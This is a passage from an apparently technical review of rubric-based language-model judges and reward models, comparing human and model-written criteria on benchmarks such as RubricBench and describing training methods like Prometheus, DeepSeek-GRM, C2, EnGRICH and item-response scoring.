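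A similar thing happened when a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded an answer that assumed 3 per cent. In both cases the model-written rubric covered how to carry out the request but not the problem with the request.

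This blind spot is most serious where the right answer is a refusal. On the safety pairs, Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly 25.3 per cent of the time with its own criteria and 91.3 per cent with human ones. For a request for explicit content about a real celebrity, one model-written rubric checked whether the answer supplied the details. But there were only about 80 safety pairs, and the result depends heavily on the prompt. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same judge on the same benchmark with a prompt that told it to think about likely failures before writing criteria. Its accuracy on the safety pairs was 50.0 per cent, about twice as high but still no better than guessing.

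Zhang and colleagues also compared the lists item by item, using another language model to decide whether each generated criterion tested the same thing as a human one. Five methods of prompting a model for criteria recovered between 26.3 and 53.8 per cent of the human criteria. The best of them, CheckEval, starts from general criteria that people chose. Between 54.1 and 76.2 per cent of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric, and Zhang and colleagues call these "hallucinated".

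"Hallucinated" is too harsh a label for model-written criteria that don't match any in the human rubric. Three of the five methods wrote about 13 to 15 criteria per instruction, while most human rubrics have four to six. If a list of 15 covered all six human criteria once each, the other nine, or 60 per cent, would still count as hallucinated. Many of the unmatched criteria could be reasonable requirements that people left out to keep the rubric short.

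A separate analysis in the same paper suggests this too. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to the user's request, and gave the lowest rating, meaning irrelevant or invented, to 17.9 per cent of model-written criteria and 10.1 per cent of human ones. Missing criteria are probably a more serious weakness, because a judge can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, while a harmless extra criterion dilutes the score.

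### Why accuracy stops near 85 per cent

Even with human rubrics, the best judge in the table got only 85.3 per cent of the pairs right. People using the same rubrics reached only 92 per cent on a sample of 100 pairs, so part of the shortfall comes from the labels and the limits of any checklist. The rest comes from how models apply criteria. Zhang and colleagues describe four kinds of failure, with an example of each, but don't say how common each is.

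In the first, which they call the soft-constraint fallacy, the judge notices that an answer fails an essential requirement and chooses it anyway. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer supplied only a fragment, but preferred it because it explained the problem better.

In implicit re-weighting, the judge changes the relative importance of the criteria. A rubric for a comic script required both a real NFL quarterback and screenplay format. The judge found that neither answer met the first requirement. It then counted the items each answer met and chose the one with four out of five, as though the essential quarterback requirement counted the same as any other item.

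Another failure, called missing decision semantics, is that the rubric doesn't say how to turn its verdicts into a choice. In one example, two answers about drinking water both met every criterion, so the judge invented a further consideration to choose between them.

Finally, judges tend not to reject answers. On an SQL request like the one above, the judge picked code because it compiled, though it contained only comments where the conversion should have been. The rubric implied that an answer without a working subset should be rejected.

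Zhang and colleagues attribute all four failures to the judges because the human rubrics were correct. This seems unfair in two of the cases. A judge has no basis for choosing between two answers that both fully satisfy the rubric, and it is reasonable for a judge to count items equally when the list has no weights. Zhang and colleagues themselves propose marking which criteria are essential and adding weights, both of which would be improvements to the rubric.

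Sun and colleagues examined 42 pairs that a judge got wrong both with the human rubric and with criteria from their method. They attributed 18 to differences of taste that no criterion could settle. In 19, the judge had a suitable criterion but couldn't apply it reliably, for example because it required checking a multi-step calculation in chemistry. In the other five, they thought the human label was probably wrong.

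### How much of the gap carries over to ordinary answers

RubricBench is deliberately difficult. Zhang and colleagues kept pairs in which the instruction was complex, the worse answer looked better, or the reasoning contained hidden errors. A worse answer could count as looking better if it was at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone. To find hidden errors, the researchers had judge models write out evaluations and kept examples with at least two distinct reasoning mistakes. If those mistakes were the judges' own, some pairs were selected because models misjudge them.

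The effect shows in the first column of the table, where DeepSeek-v3.2 without a rubric was right 38.8 per cent of the time. Guessing at random would be right half the time, and a judge does worse than that only if something systematically misleads it. So the benchmark shows how much good criteria can help when the worse response looks better, and the gap of about 26 points shouldn't be taken as an estimate for ordinary pairs.

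Any rubric has much less room to help on more typical pairs. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on three general benchmarks of preference judgement. It averaged 87.0 per cent without a rubric, so even perfect criteria could add only 13 points. Its average fell to 78.5 per cent when it used criteria it had written itself.

Model-written criteria lower accuracy on some tests and raise it on others. On one set of chat pairs, accuracy fell from 96.1 to 80.7 per cent, but on a test of whether answers follow precise instructions it rose from 67.5 to 70.2. Using a different judge, Liu and colleagues found that the criteria lowered accuracy on the same chat pairs from 89.6 to 79.6 per cent and raised it on the precise-instruction test from 13.2 to 42.5. Average accuracy across their ten tests rose from 64.9 to 71.3 per cent. Model-written criteria seem to help when the instruction contains definite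 requirements that a quick judgement would miss. They can make judgements worse when the judge's overall impression is already reliable.

It isn't clear that self-written criteria help on RubricBench. Every judge improved in the original experiment, but when Sun and colleagues ran five judges on the same pairs, they averaged 57.4 per cent without a rubric and 57.3 with a self-written one. GPT-5.4, a newer model, scored 61.1 per cent without a rubric and 60.3 with one. GPT-4o-mini's score without a rubric also differed between the studies, at 40.2 per cent in one and 56.1 in the other, so small differences in setup evidently matter a great deal. The advantage of human criteria appears in both studies and is much larger than these discrepancies.

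### An attempt to close the gap

Sun and colleagues think models write poor criteria because they list qualities of good answers in general, such as clarity and completeness. Both answers in a close pair will usually have these qualities, and a useful criterion has to distinguish between the two. Sun and colleagues therefore collect criteria from preference pairs, as OpenRubrics does, but their method stores the criteria in a shared bank and learns which ones to use for which prompts.

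For an instruction x and answers a and b, the method computes a margin:

F(x, a, b) = Σ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ(x, a, b)

The sum runs over every criterion i in the bank. The value z is 1 if the judge passes only a, −1 if it passes only b, and 0 if it passes both or neither, with 0.25 added or subtracted depending on which answer the judge thinks is better on that criterion. The weight w measures how important the criterion is in general, and α measures how relevant it is to this instruction, which is zero for most criteria. Answer a wins if F is positive.

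Training adjusts α and w to reduce log(1 + e^(−F)) on pairs where people preferred a. This loss is large when F is negative and shrinks as F grows, so it penalises choosing the wrong answer and, more lightly, choosing the right one by a narrow margin. After each round, the researchers collect the pairs that the bank still ranks incorrectly or ranks correctly by only a narrow margin. A language model writes a plausible but inferior alternative to each preferred answer, then proposes new criteria to distinguish the two. The name comes from support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose boundary depends on the examples closest to it.

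After three rounds, the bank held 1,024 criteria. For a new instruction, the method picks six of them before it is given any answers. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the method scored 82.8 per cent on RubricBench, compared with 59.0 using the judge's own criteria and 83.1 using the human rubrics. With four other judges and no retraining, it scored 77.4 to 82.4 per cent.

This nearly removes the gap in accuracy, but there is reason to doubt that the method has learned what human experts look for. The human rubrics and the bank led to different choices on 307 of the 1,147 pairs. Each was wrong on about 17 per cent of pairs. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 33 pairs, and both were actually wrong on 42. The two kinds of criteria therefore reach about the same accuracy in largely different ways.

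The bank still has the weakness that the SQL example exposed. When a user pasted in 29 unlabelled numbers, the bank ranked a confident calculation above a request for clarification. It also has no criterion for whether an answer did the task at all. Asked to polish a personal statement, one model returned a list of suggestions and another returned the revised statement. The bank ranked the suggestions higher because they were well organised.

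The details of the result are also odd. Accuracy was 81.5 per cent with only the highest-ranked criterion, almost as high as with six, whereas weighting the six equally gave 64.3 per cent. Nearly all the accuracy therefore seems to come from one criterion, which the method picks from the words and short phrases in the instruction. Criteria about code made up only 32 of roughly 45,700 selections on RubricBench, yet accuracy on the coding pairs was 83.4 per cent. If that count is right, the judge was separating good code from bad almost entirely with criteria that were not about code.

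One possible explanation is that the bank rewards brevity and staying on topic, which would work unusually well on a benchmark whose worse answers are often too long. The training data also came from HelpSteer3, one of RubricBench's sources. The researchers removed training examples that shared a run of 13 words with the tests, but this doesn't remove similarities in the kinds of prompts or in how annotators chose between answers. On the general benchmarks, where the worse answers weren't selected in this way, the method averaged 87.2 per cent, almost the same as the judge's 87.0 with no rubric.

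### When experts write different criteria

All these comparisons treat one human rubric as the standard, but experts may not agree on what that standard should be. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested models on 615 questions from business school cases. A language model turned each instructor's written solution into a checklist. To validate the checklists, three annotators who had graded in business schools wrote their own rubrics and marked the answers before seeing the automated versions.

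The annotators often gave the same answer different marks, so Patel and colleagues conclude that an automated score can't be expected to match any one person's. Automated and human scores had a moderate correlation of 0.54 on a small sample of ten assignments that all three annotators had marked. The annotators rated every automated rubric as acceptable or mainly acceptable, even for questions where they had just written a different one. More than one rubric may therefore be adequate for the same question, although it is easier to approve a reasonable list than to notice what it lacks.

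Human rubrics can also be wrong. In one pair that Sun and colleagues examined, the prompt asked for a polite email saying that the user had no partners yet. The human rubric rewarded completeness, which favoured a long reply full of topics the user hadn't raised. On a fiction prompt, the verdict depended on whether the answer named a particular breakfast food. On 152 pairs in all, the judge chose wrongly with the human rubric and correctly with the bank.

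RubricBench handles disagreement between annotators by keeping only the criteria that remain after a senior reviewer merges their two lists. This is a sensible way to make a reliable benchmark, but the finished rubric no longer shows where the annotators differed. Merging also makes the item-by-item comparison hard to interpret. The best prompting method recovered only 53.8 per cent of the human criteria, but a second expert working alone might not have recovered many more.

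## Training models to apply criteria

LLMCrit put criteria in the prompt without changing the model's weights, so the result depended on how well the model could already use criteria. In 2023, open models were poor at this. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, found that even a 70-billion-parameter open model fell well short of GPT-4 at scoring answers against a user-written rubric. But GPT-4 was expensive and OpenAI could change it at any time, so the researchers trained a small open model to do the scoring.

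### Learning from examples of scored answers

Kim and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which shows a model an input together with the output it should produce, then adjusts the weights to make that output more probable. Each training input had four parts: an instruction, an answer to evaluate, a rubric, and a reference answer that deserved full marks. The rubric was a single criterion with a description of what each score from 1 to 5 would mean. The target was written feedback followed by the score, so the loss for one example is

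−log p(feedback, score | instruction, answer, rubric, reference answer)

which shrinks as the model gives the target text a higher probability.

The researchers wrote 50 rubrics and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and, for each instruction, five answers with feedback, one for each score, making 100,000 examples in total. Each score is the one GPT-4 was told to aim for when it wrote the answer, and no one graded the answers afterwards to set it.

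The researchers trained two versions of Llama-2-Chat on this data. On 45 test items, each with its own rubric, scores from the 13-billion-parameter version had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the cheaper GPT-3.5-Turbo. The sample was small and left out coding and mathematics. On three outside benchmarks, the trained model's scores had a correlation of only about 0.47 with GPT-4's, compared with between −0.02 and 0.27 for Llama before training.

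Kim and colleagues also ran an ablation test, training versions of the 7-billion-parameter model with one ingredient missing. The table shows how well each version's scores correlate with the intended scores, on both training-set rubrics and new ones, and with GPT-4's scores on Vicuna Bench, an outside benchmark.

| Version | Familiar rubrics | New rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
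| No rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| No written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| No reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

The rubric does contribute, since removing it lowered the correlation by about 0.10 on new rubrics and on Vicuna Bench. But a model trained without any rubric still reached 0.745 on criteria it had never seen. An answer that GPT-4 wrote to deserve 1 out of 5 is probably bad in ways anyone would notice, and the reference answer shows what a top-scoring answer looks like, such as a playful one when the criterion is a playful tone. Most of the high correlation therefore doesn't show that the model applies the criterion. A better test would have the model score one answer under two criteria on which it deserves different marks.

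*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) similarly concludes that fine-tuning a judge on a single evaluation task turns it into a classifier overfitted to its training data, meaning that it learns patterns that don't hold elsewhere. The researchers compared a judge that wrote out its evaluation with one whose text output they had replaced with a simple classification layer, and the two performed equally well.

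### Criteria for each question

In *Praetor*, Leng, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this rigidity by varying the training inputs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 947,000 evaluation examples in Chinese and English, some asking for a score and others for a choice between two answers. A language model wrote criteria for each question, whereas earlier projects had often used one list for a whole type of task. Two models then wrote critiques with scores, and the researchers kept an example only if the scores matched.

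For each example, they chose at random whether to include the criteria in the input and whether to include a reference answer. The target was a critique and a result, preceded by the criteria when the input lacked them, so the model also learned to write its own criteria. The loss has the same form as for Prometheus, averaged over the four kinds of input. An extra term for 300,000 ordinary instructions kept the model from forgetting how to follow instructions.

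Tailoring the criteria helped a little. When the researchers used a shared list for each task type instead, the correlation with reference scores fell from 0.76 to 0.73. The judge also chose the labelled answer in both orders of presentation for fewer pairs, 63.4 per cent compared with 65.7. Leaving out the quality filters had a larger effect, lowering the two figures to 0.70 and 62.8 per cent.

Most of Praetor's improvement over Prometheus on FLASK, an outside benchmark, came from a better base model. Praetor scored 0.69 and Prometheus 0.47, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already scored 0.66 before Praetor's training. Training added more on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark, where the correlation rose from 0.68 to 0.81.

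Leng and colleagues report higher correlations when Praetor receives criteria than when it doesn't. The correlations are for marks on separate dimensions when it receives criteria and for total scores when it doesn't, so they can't isolate the effect of the criteria. GPT-4o mini, which had none of Praetor's training, shows almost the same difference.

### Rewarding the right choice

Fine-tuning on examples requires a person or model to write feedback for the judge to imitate, while reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the judge's own output. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train judges at the Chinese company DeepSeek, in a method called self-principled critique tuning. Given a question and one or more answers, the judge writes its own criteria for that question, called "principles", then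 a critique, then a score from 1 to 10 for each answer.

The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the format. They sampled several judgements for each question and discarded the wrong ones, along with questions the model always got right. For some hard questions, they put the correct choice in the prompt and kept the judgement if its scores agreed with that choice. When given the answer, the model sometimes cut the critique short, especially on reasoning tasks, and so reached the right verdict without the evaluation that should have produced it.

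The reinforcement learning stage used a method called GRPO. The judge writes several judgements of the same input, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. When there is more than one answer, the reward is

- 1 if the labelled best answer gets a higher score than every other answer
- −1 otherwise

This reward does not depend on the content of the principles or the critique. In the earlier example of the leaflet that limits a patient to four tablets a day, a judgement that ranks the answer "Four tablets" higher because it states the limit correctly receives a reward of 1, and so does one that ranks it higher because it is short.

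Over a whole training run, the reward can penalise bad principles. A judge that always favours short answers will lose reward on questions where the longer answer is labelled better. Training should therefore favour principles that agree with the labels across many examples. However, this doesn't protect against biases that the labels share, and it can't show that a particular verdict came from the principles written above it.

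The resulting model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, averaged 69.9 per cent over four sets of tests, compared with 68.8 before reinforcement learning. Without principles it averaged 67.5. When the researchers added up the scores from eight judgements of each question, the figures were 70.6 with principles and 68.0 without. Writing principles evidently helps, but the comparison doesn't show whether this is because of their content or because they give the model more text in which to reason before giving a score. Testing the model with principles written for a different question would separate the two explanations.

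A conventional reward model that outputs only a number, trained from the same base model on compatible data, averaged 68.6. It did better than DeepSeek-GRM on two of the four sets and worse on the other two. On the set that tests objective correctness, it scored 66.7 per cent to DeepSeek-GRM's 59.8. DeepSeek-GRM's small overall lead therefore doesn't mean that a judge which writes out its principles is better at spotting wrong answers.

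### Learning when a rubric misleads

A judge that follows criteria faithfully will also follow bad ones. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) measured how much bad rubrics reduce the accuracy of two 8-billion-parameter judges. Each judge's base model wrote five rubrics for each pair of answers, and GPT-5 rated the quality of the rubrics. The paper then tested the judges on 300 difficult pairs that had at least one good and one bad rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs they judged correctly.

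| Rubric supplied | Tulu3-8B judge | Qwen3-8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| High quality | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Low quality | 39.6 | 49.3 |

Each column uses the same judge and answers, so these verdicts did depend on the rubric. The size of the benefit is less certain, because knowledge of the right answer influenced which rubrics counted as good. GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on whether they distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one.

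C2 trains one model to write helpful rubrics and another, the verifier, to decide whether to trust them. C2 needs only pairs of answers with a label for the better one. The leaflet can serve as a training example, with invented probabilities. Answer A is long and considerate but gives the limit as six tablets. Answer B is "Four tablets" and is labeled as the better answer.

The base model first judges the pair without a rubric. Suppose it gives B a probability of 0.40 and A a probability of 0.60. Its margin is the logarithm of the probability of the labelled answer minus that of the other:

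ln 0.40 − ln 0.60 = −0.41

The negative margin means the model favours the wrong answer. The same model then writes 16 rubrics and judges the pair again with each one. Three of these rubrics, each shortened to one question, are enough to show the procedure.

| Rubric | Probability of B | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer give the limit as four tablets? | 0.90 | 2.20 | Helpful |
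| Is the answer easy to read? | 0.45 | −0.20 | None |
| Does the answer give detailed practical advice? | 0.15 | −1.73 | Misleading |

A rubric counts as helpful if its margin is above both zero and the margin without a rubric, and as misleading if its margin is below both. The question about readability raised the margin, but the model still favoured A, so the question gets no label. C2 keeps the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair and drops pairs that don't have both.

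The rubric writer learns from these two by direct preference optimisation, which makes the helpful rubric more probable relative to the misleading one. The verifier learns by GRPO. It receives the question, both answers and one of the rubrics, and must label the rubric before choosing an answer. It earns 1 or −1 each for following the output format, choosing the right answer and labelling the rubric correctly. Suppose it receives the rubric about practical advice and writes four judgements in the correct format. If the three parts of the reward count equally, the rewards are as follows.

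| Label given to the rubric | Answer chosen | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | B | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Helpful | B | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |
| Misleading | A | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 |
| Helpful | A | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |

The average is 1, so training makes the first judgement more likely and the last less likely. The verifier also trains on the same pairs without a rubric.

After training, the rubric writer produces one rubric for each new pair. If the verifier rates the rubric as helpful, the choice it made using that rubric stands. If not, the verifier judges again without a rubric. In the leaflet example, an untrained model would then go back to its original preference for A, so rejecting a bad rubric doesn't guarantee a good verdict.

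Across four benchmarks, the Qwen3-8B version of C2 averaged 78.5 per cent. A judge trained on the same preferences without rubrics averaged 74.7 per cent, or 75.6 when given rubrics from its own base model. With Tulu3-8B, C2 averaged 58.3 per cent, while the other judge averaged 55.0 without rubrics and 52.8 with them. C2 uses about two and a half times as much text per judgement, but it still led by two to three points when the researchers gave the rubric-free judge the same amount of computation and let it vote across several judgements.

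The gap between C2 and the ordinary judge was largest when rubrics were bad. When nine out of ten were low quality, the Qwen3-8B version of C2 was right on 70 per cent of pairs, compared with 52 per cent for the ordinary judge. Training on misleading examples mattered more than any other part of the method. Without them, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 83.5 to 80.7 per cent.

C2's reward tests more than a reward for the final choice alone, because the verifier also has to predict how a rubric affects a judgement. But "helpful" means only that the rubric moved the base model towards the label. "Is the answer under ten words?" would probably count as helpful for the leaflet, though brevity is no evidence that a dose limit is right. Kawabata and Sugawara also took their training pairs from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model, so the training fitted the rubrics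 to another model's preferences.

Teaching a judge to overrule its criteria is sensible when another model wrote them, but it can lead the judge to reject criteria that a person chose deliberately. Someone who sets an unusual standard, such as explaining a contract in words a ten-year-old knows, wants the judge to apply it even if most readers would prefer the other answer. The Tulu3 version showed a mild form of this problem. It did slightly worse than the ordinary judge when nine out of ten rubrics were good, and Kawabata and Sugawara suggest that weaker models reject useful rubrics.

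### Rewarding the reasons as well

In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to reward a model more for choosing the better answer for a good reason than for choosing it for a bad one. They used 60,000 pairs of answers with preference labels, 12,000 of which also had critiques written by people. A large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, extracted the key points from these critiques. A second system, MetaCritic, learned to list such points from the question and answers alone, so it could supply them for the other 48,000 pairs.

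The judge in training writes a critique and chooses an answer. MetaCritic then marks each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critique. If the numbers of each are m, u and e, the critique's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

This is the F1 score from information retrieval, which combines the share of the correct points that a text includes with the share of its points that are correct. A misstated point adds twice as much to the denominator as an omitted one. The judge's reward is −1 for a malformed output, 0 for the wrong choice, and 1 + λq for the right choice, where λ sets the critique's weight.

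For the leaflet, the key points might be that A exceeds the stated limit, that B gives the limit correctly, and that B omits the size of each tablet. A critique that chooses B because it is concise matches none of these points and scores 1. A critique that chooses B and makes only the first two points has q = 4/5 and scores 1 + 0.8λ. A critique that makes all three points but chooses A scores 0. Li and colleagues give no credit in that case because a judge might otherwise learn to gain points for good remarks while choosing badly.

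If the judge chooses wrongly on every attempt at a pair, all the rewards are equal and it learns nothing. The researchers then show it the key points it missed or misstated, without revealing the right choice, and ask it to try again. MetaCritic is used only during training, so the finished judge works without a supplied rubric.

With the model Gemma3-12B, EnGRICH averaged 70.3 per cent over seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4 per cent when the reward covered only the format and the final choice. The researchers also took pairs with human critiques where the judge had chosen correctly, and used GPT-5.5 to check whether the judge's main arguments matched the human critic's. They failed to match in 17.1 per cent of cases with EnGRICH and 25.8 per cent without the reward for key points.

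This is direct evidence that models rewarded for correct choices still justify many of them poorly. Even with EnGRICH, about one correct choice in six was justified by arguments that the human critic mostly didn't share, though some may have been valid points the human hadn't made.

The improvement depends on good key points. MetaCritic's list-writing component normally keeps training alongside the judge, and is rewarded when its lists score critiques with correct choices above critiques with wrong ones. When the researchers froze this component after its initial training on human critiques, the seven benchmark scores averaged 66.7 per cent, slightly worse than rewarding the choice alone. The component's later training uses preference labels for most pairs, so the finished lists partly reflect which points go with a correct choice, as well as what people wrote.

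EnGRICH's reward can establish that a critique contains the right points, but not that those points led to the judge's choice. The judge could choose an answer for its length and then write a plausible justification.

### Whether the verdict depends on the criterion

The experiments on Prometheus and DeepSeek-GRM removed criteria, and those on C2 supplied bad ones. A more demanding test keeps the answer fixed and reverses the criterion. A judge that passes an answer under the criterion "recommends a doctor's visit" should fail the same answer under "does not recommend a doctor's visit".

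In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations with criteria written by physicians. Another language model, Mistral-7B, reversed the criteria, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The judge changed its verdict on only 16.8 per cent of one model's answers and 32.2 per cent of another's. In a separate test, the researchers kept the criterion and had Mistral-7B write one answer to meet it and one to violate it. The judge gave the expected opposite verdicts in 37.7 per cent of 493 pairs.

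Bagaria and colleagues assume that a good judge would change its verdict every time, which is too strict unless each new criterion exactly negates the old one. Suppose the original criterion is "advises seeing a doctor within a day" and the reversed one is "advises against seeing a doctor". An answer that never mentions doctors fails both, so a judge would be right to fail it both times. Mistral-7B is also a small model, and some of its answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended. These problems could explain part of the shortfall, but they would have to affect most of the pairs to explain all of it.

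The same researchers trained a classifier on the text of the criteria without the answers, and it predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because some criteria are harder to meet than others, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the wording.

The judge in these tests was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was prompted to judge but not trained for it. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to build Praetor, so running the reversal test on both would show whether fine-tuning makes verdicts more sensitive to the criterion. The main ablations for Praetor and the other four methods don't include such a test.

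Stronger models also sometimes substitute their own standards for the criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English answer when the criterion required Chinese, because the answer matched the language of the user's prompt. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 failed a satisfactory answer for not calling a measure necessary, which the criterion hadn't required. These selected examples don't show how often such errors occur.

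A verdict should also stay the same when only the neighbouring criteria change. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) states this as a formal condition. If M(c, R)[r] is the verdict that judge M gives on criterion r when it evaluates conversation c with the list R, then

M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

for any two lists R and R′ that contain r. The paper's proposed remedy for judges that break this condition is self-distillation, a form of training in which a model learns from its own outputs.

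## Checking each criterion and adding up the verdicts

Once a judge has compared an answer with every criterion, the verdicts still have to become a single number if anyone wants to rank answers or train on them. The usual method is to add up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divide by the total weight. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score of answer y to prompt q as

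R(q, y) = Σ wⱼzⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and zⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. A judge can also supply the probability that the answer meets the criterion, which then replaces zⱼ.

The medicine leaflet, for example, allows one 500 mg tablet every six hours and at most four in 24 hours. Answer A is "Take one tablet of this analgesic every six hours, and no more than four in 24 hours." Answer B is the long, considerate reply quoted earlier, which is correct except that it gives the 24-hour limit as six tablets.

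| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the limit as four tablets in 24 hours | 3 | Met | Not met |
| States the six-hour gap between doses | 2 | Met | Met |
| States the dose in milligrams | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Uses no unexplained medical terms | 1 | Not met | Met |

A scores (3 + 2)/7 = 5/7 and B scores (2 + 1 + 1)/7 = 4/7, so A wins. With equal weights, the same verdicts would make B the winner, 3/4 to 2/4.

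Suppose the judge sees that B states a daily limit and passes B on the first criterion without checking the number. B's score rises to 7/7 despite its dangerous mistake, which puts it ahead of A. The only other single errors that could put B ahead are failing A on the limit or on the six-hour gap. A mistake on either of the one-point criteria would leave A ahead.

Rubrics often list faults as well as merits. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives faults negative weights and divides the total by the positive weights alone. Xie and colleagues instead give each fault a positive weight, which an answer earns by avoiding the fault. If a rubric has one merit and one fault of equal weight, an empty answer scores 0 by the first method and 0.5 by the second. Both methods rank answers to the same prompt identically, because the second total is the first plus a constant. Rao and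 Callison-Burch's grading software raises negative scores to zero, which hides the differences among answers that would score below zero.

### Asking for one overall score

The alternative is to give the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single rating, for example from 1 to 10. *Rubrics as Rewards* tried both methods. A single rating needs only one call, and the judge can account for combinations that a sum misses, such as a wrong dose that makes clear writing worthless. But the judge then weights the criteria itself, and may do so badly. On RubricBench, judges sometimes identified that an answer failed an essential requirement and chose it anyway. A single rating also gives a reviewer no verdicts on individual criteria to check.

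A preference label loses the same information. Xie and colleagues point out that we can work out which of two answers scores higher from their verdicts, but can't recover the verdicts from the preference. With four criteria, each answer has 16 possible sets of verdicts, so a pair of answers has 256. Under the weights above, A scores higher in 110 of these. Someone who knows only that A scored higher can't tell which of the 110 occurred, or whether A gave the right limit.

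The verdicts determine which answer scores higher on the rubric, but people may still prefer the other answer if the rubric leaves out something they care about.

### Scoring a rubric like an exam

Adding points gives the same score to any two answers with the same total, even if one met the easy criteria and the other met the hard ones. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from educational testing. They treat the verdicts as evidence about an answer's overall quality, θ, and assume that

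P(the answer meets criterion j) = Φ(aⱼ(θ − bⱼ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at zero. The difficulty bⱼ is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination aⱼ controls how sharply that chance rises with quality. The answer's score is the value of θ that best fits all its verdicts, adjusted towards average quality so that an answer that meets every criterion doesn't get an infinite score.

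Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and discriminations of 1, and a standard normal prior pulls scores towards the average. An answer that meets only the easiest criterion scores about −0.34, and one that meets only the hardest scores about −0.25. With equal points for each criterion, both would score 1/3. It isn't obvious that the second answer deserves the higher score, because when an answer fails the easier criteria but passes the hardest, the judge may have passed it by mistake.

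A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the prompt and the criterion's text. During training, the method alternates between estimating the quality of the current answers and adjusting the network to fit the verdicts on them. It can also make fewer judge calls by first checking the criteria that should reveal the most about the answers' quality.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on this score and, separately, on ordinary points. Averaged over four datasets, the version trained on this score met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria. With half the usual number of criteria checked, it came within 0.1 points of the version trained on ordinary points from the full rubric. Each condition had only one training run, so chance could account for a difference as small as 1.7 points. All criteria were also counted equally in that comparison, whereas the version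 trained on ordinary points had learned from weighted ones.

Another test measured how well the other verdicts on an answer predict a missing one. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the full method scored 79.5 and a plain average of the other verdicts scored 69.3. The full method still scored 79.4 with every discrimination set to 1, so most of the improvement came from accounting for how hard each criterion is. When the researchers compared answers on one criterion at a time, so that its difficulty no longer helped, the plain average did just as well.

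Item response scoring also changes what a weight means. It weights each criterion by discrimination, which is how well its verdict indicates a quality that all the criteria are assumed to share, rather than by how much the criterion should matter, as points do. If fluent, thorough answers often get the tablet limit wrong, meeting that criterion will be a poor guide to whether an answer meets the others, so the method will give it little influence, even though a person would give it the most. The method therefore suits rubrics whose criteria all measure roughly the same thing, but seems risky when one requirement must not fail.

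### How errors in verdicts add up

Suppose a judge gets each verdict wrong 10 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one criterion doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. If it checks an answer against ten criteria, the chance that all ten verdicts are correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

The score suffers less than this suggests, because a mistaken pass can cancel a mistaken fail. If an answer's true score is R, its expected score from this judge is

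0.9R + 0.1(1 − R) = 0.1 + 0.8R

so on average the gap between two answers shrinks by a fifth but keeps its direction. In the leaflet example, all eight verdicts would be correct only 43 per cent of the time, yet A would still come out ahead about 75 per cent of the time. B would win 21 per cent of the time, and the rest would be ties.

A check by Xie and colleagues fits this pattern. A member of the research team and GPT-4o agreed on 90.9 per cent of verdicts by weight, and on which answer was better in 48 of 50 pairs. Those pairs were probably easier to rank than A and B, since about 40 per cent of the answers in the collection got full marks and another 28 per cent got at most 3 out of 10.

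In practice, a judge's errors on different criteria are not independent. Criteria for the same answer often depend on the same passage, so a judge that overlooks or misreads it may get several verdicts wrong. A good overall impression of the answer can also raise every verdict (the halo effect), especially when the judge considers all the criteria in one call. A lenient judge errs in the same direction each time, so its mistakes don't cancel out when the verdicts are added up.

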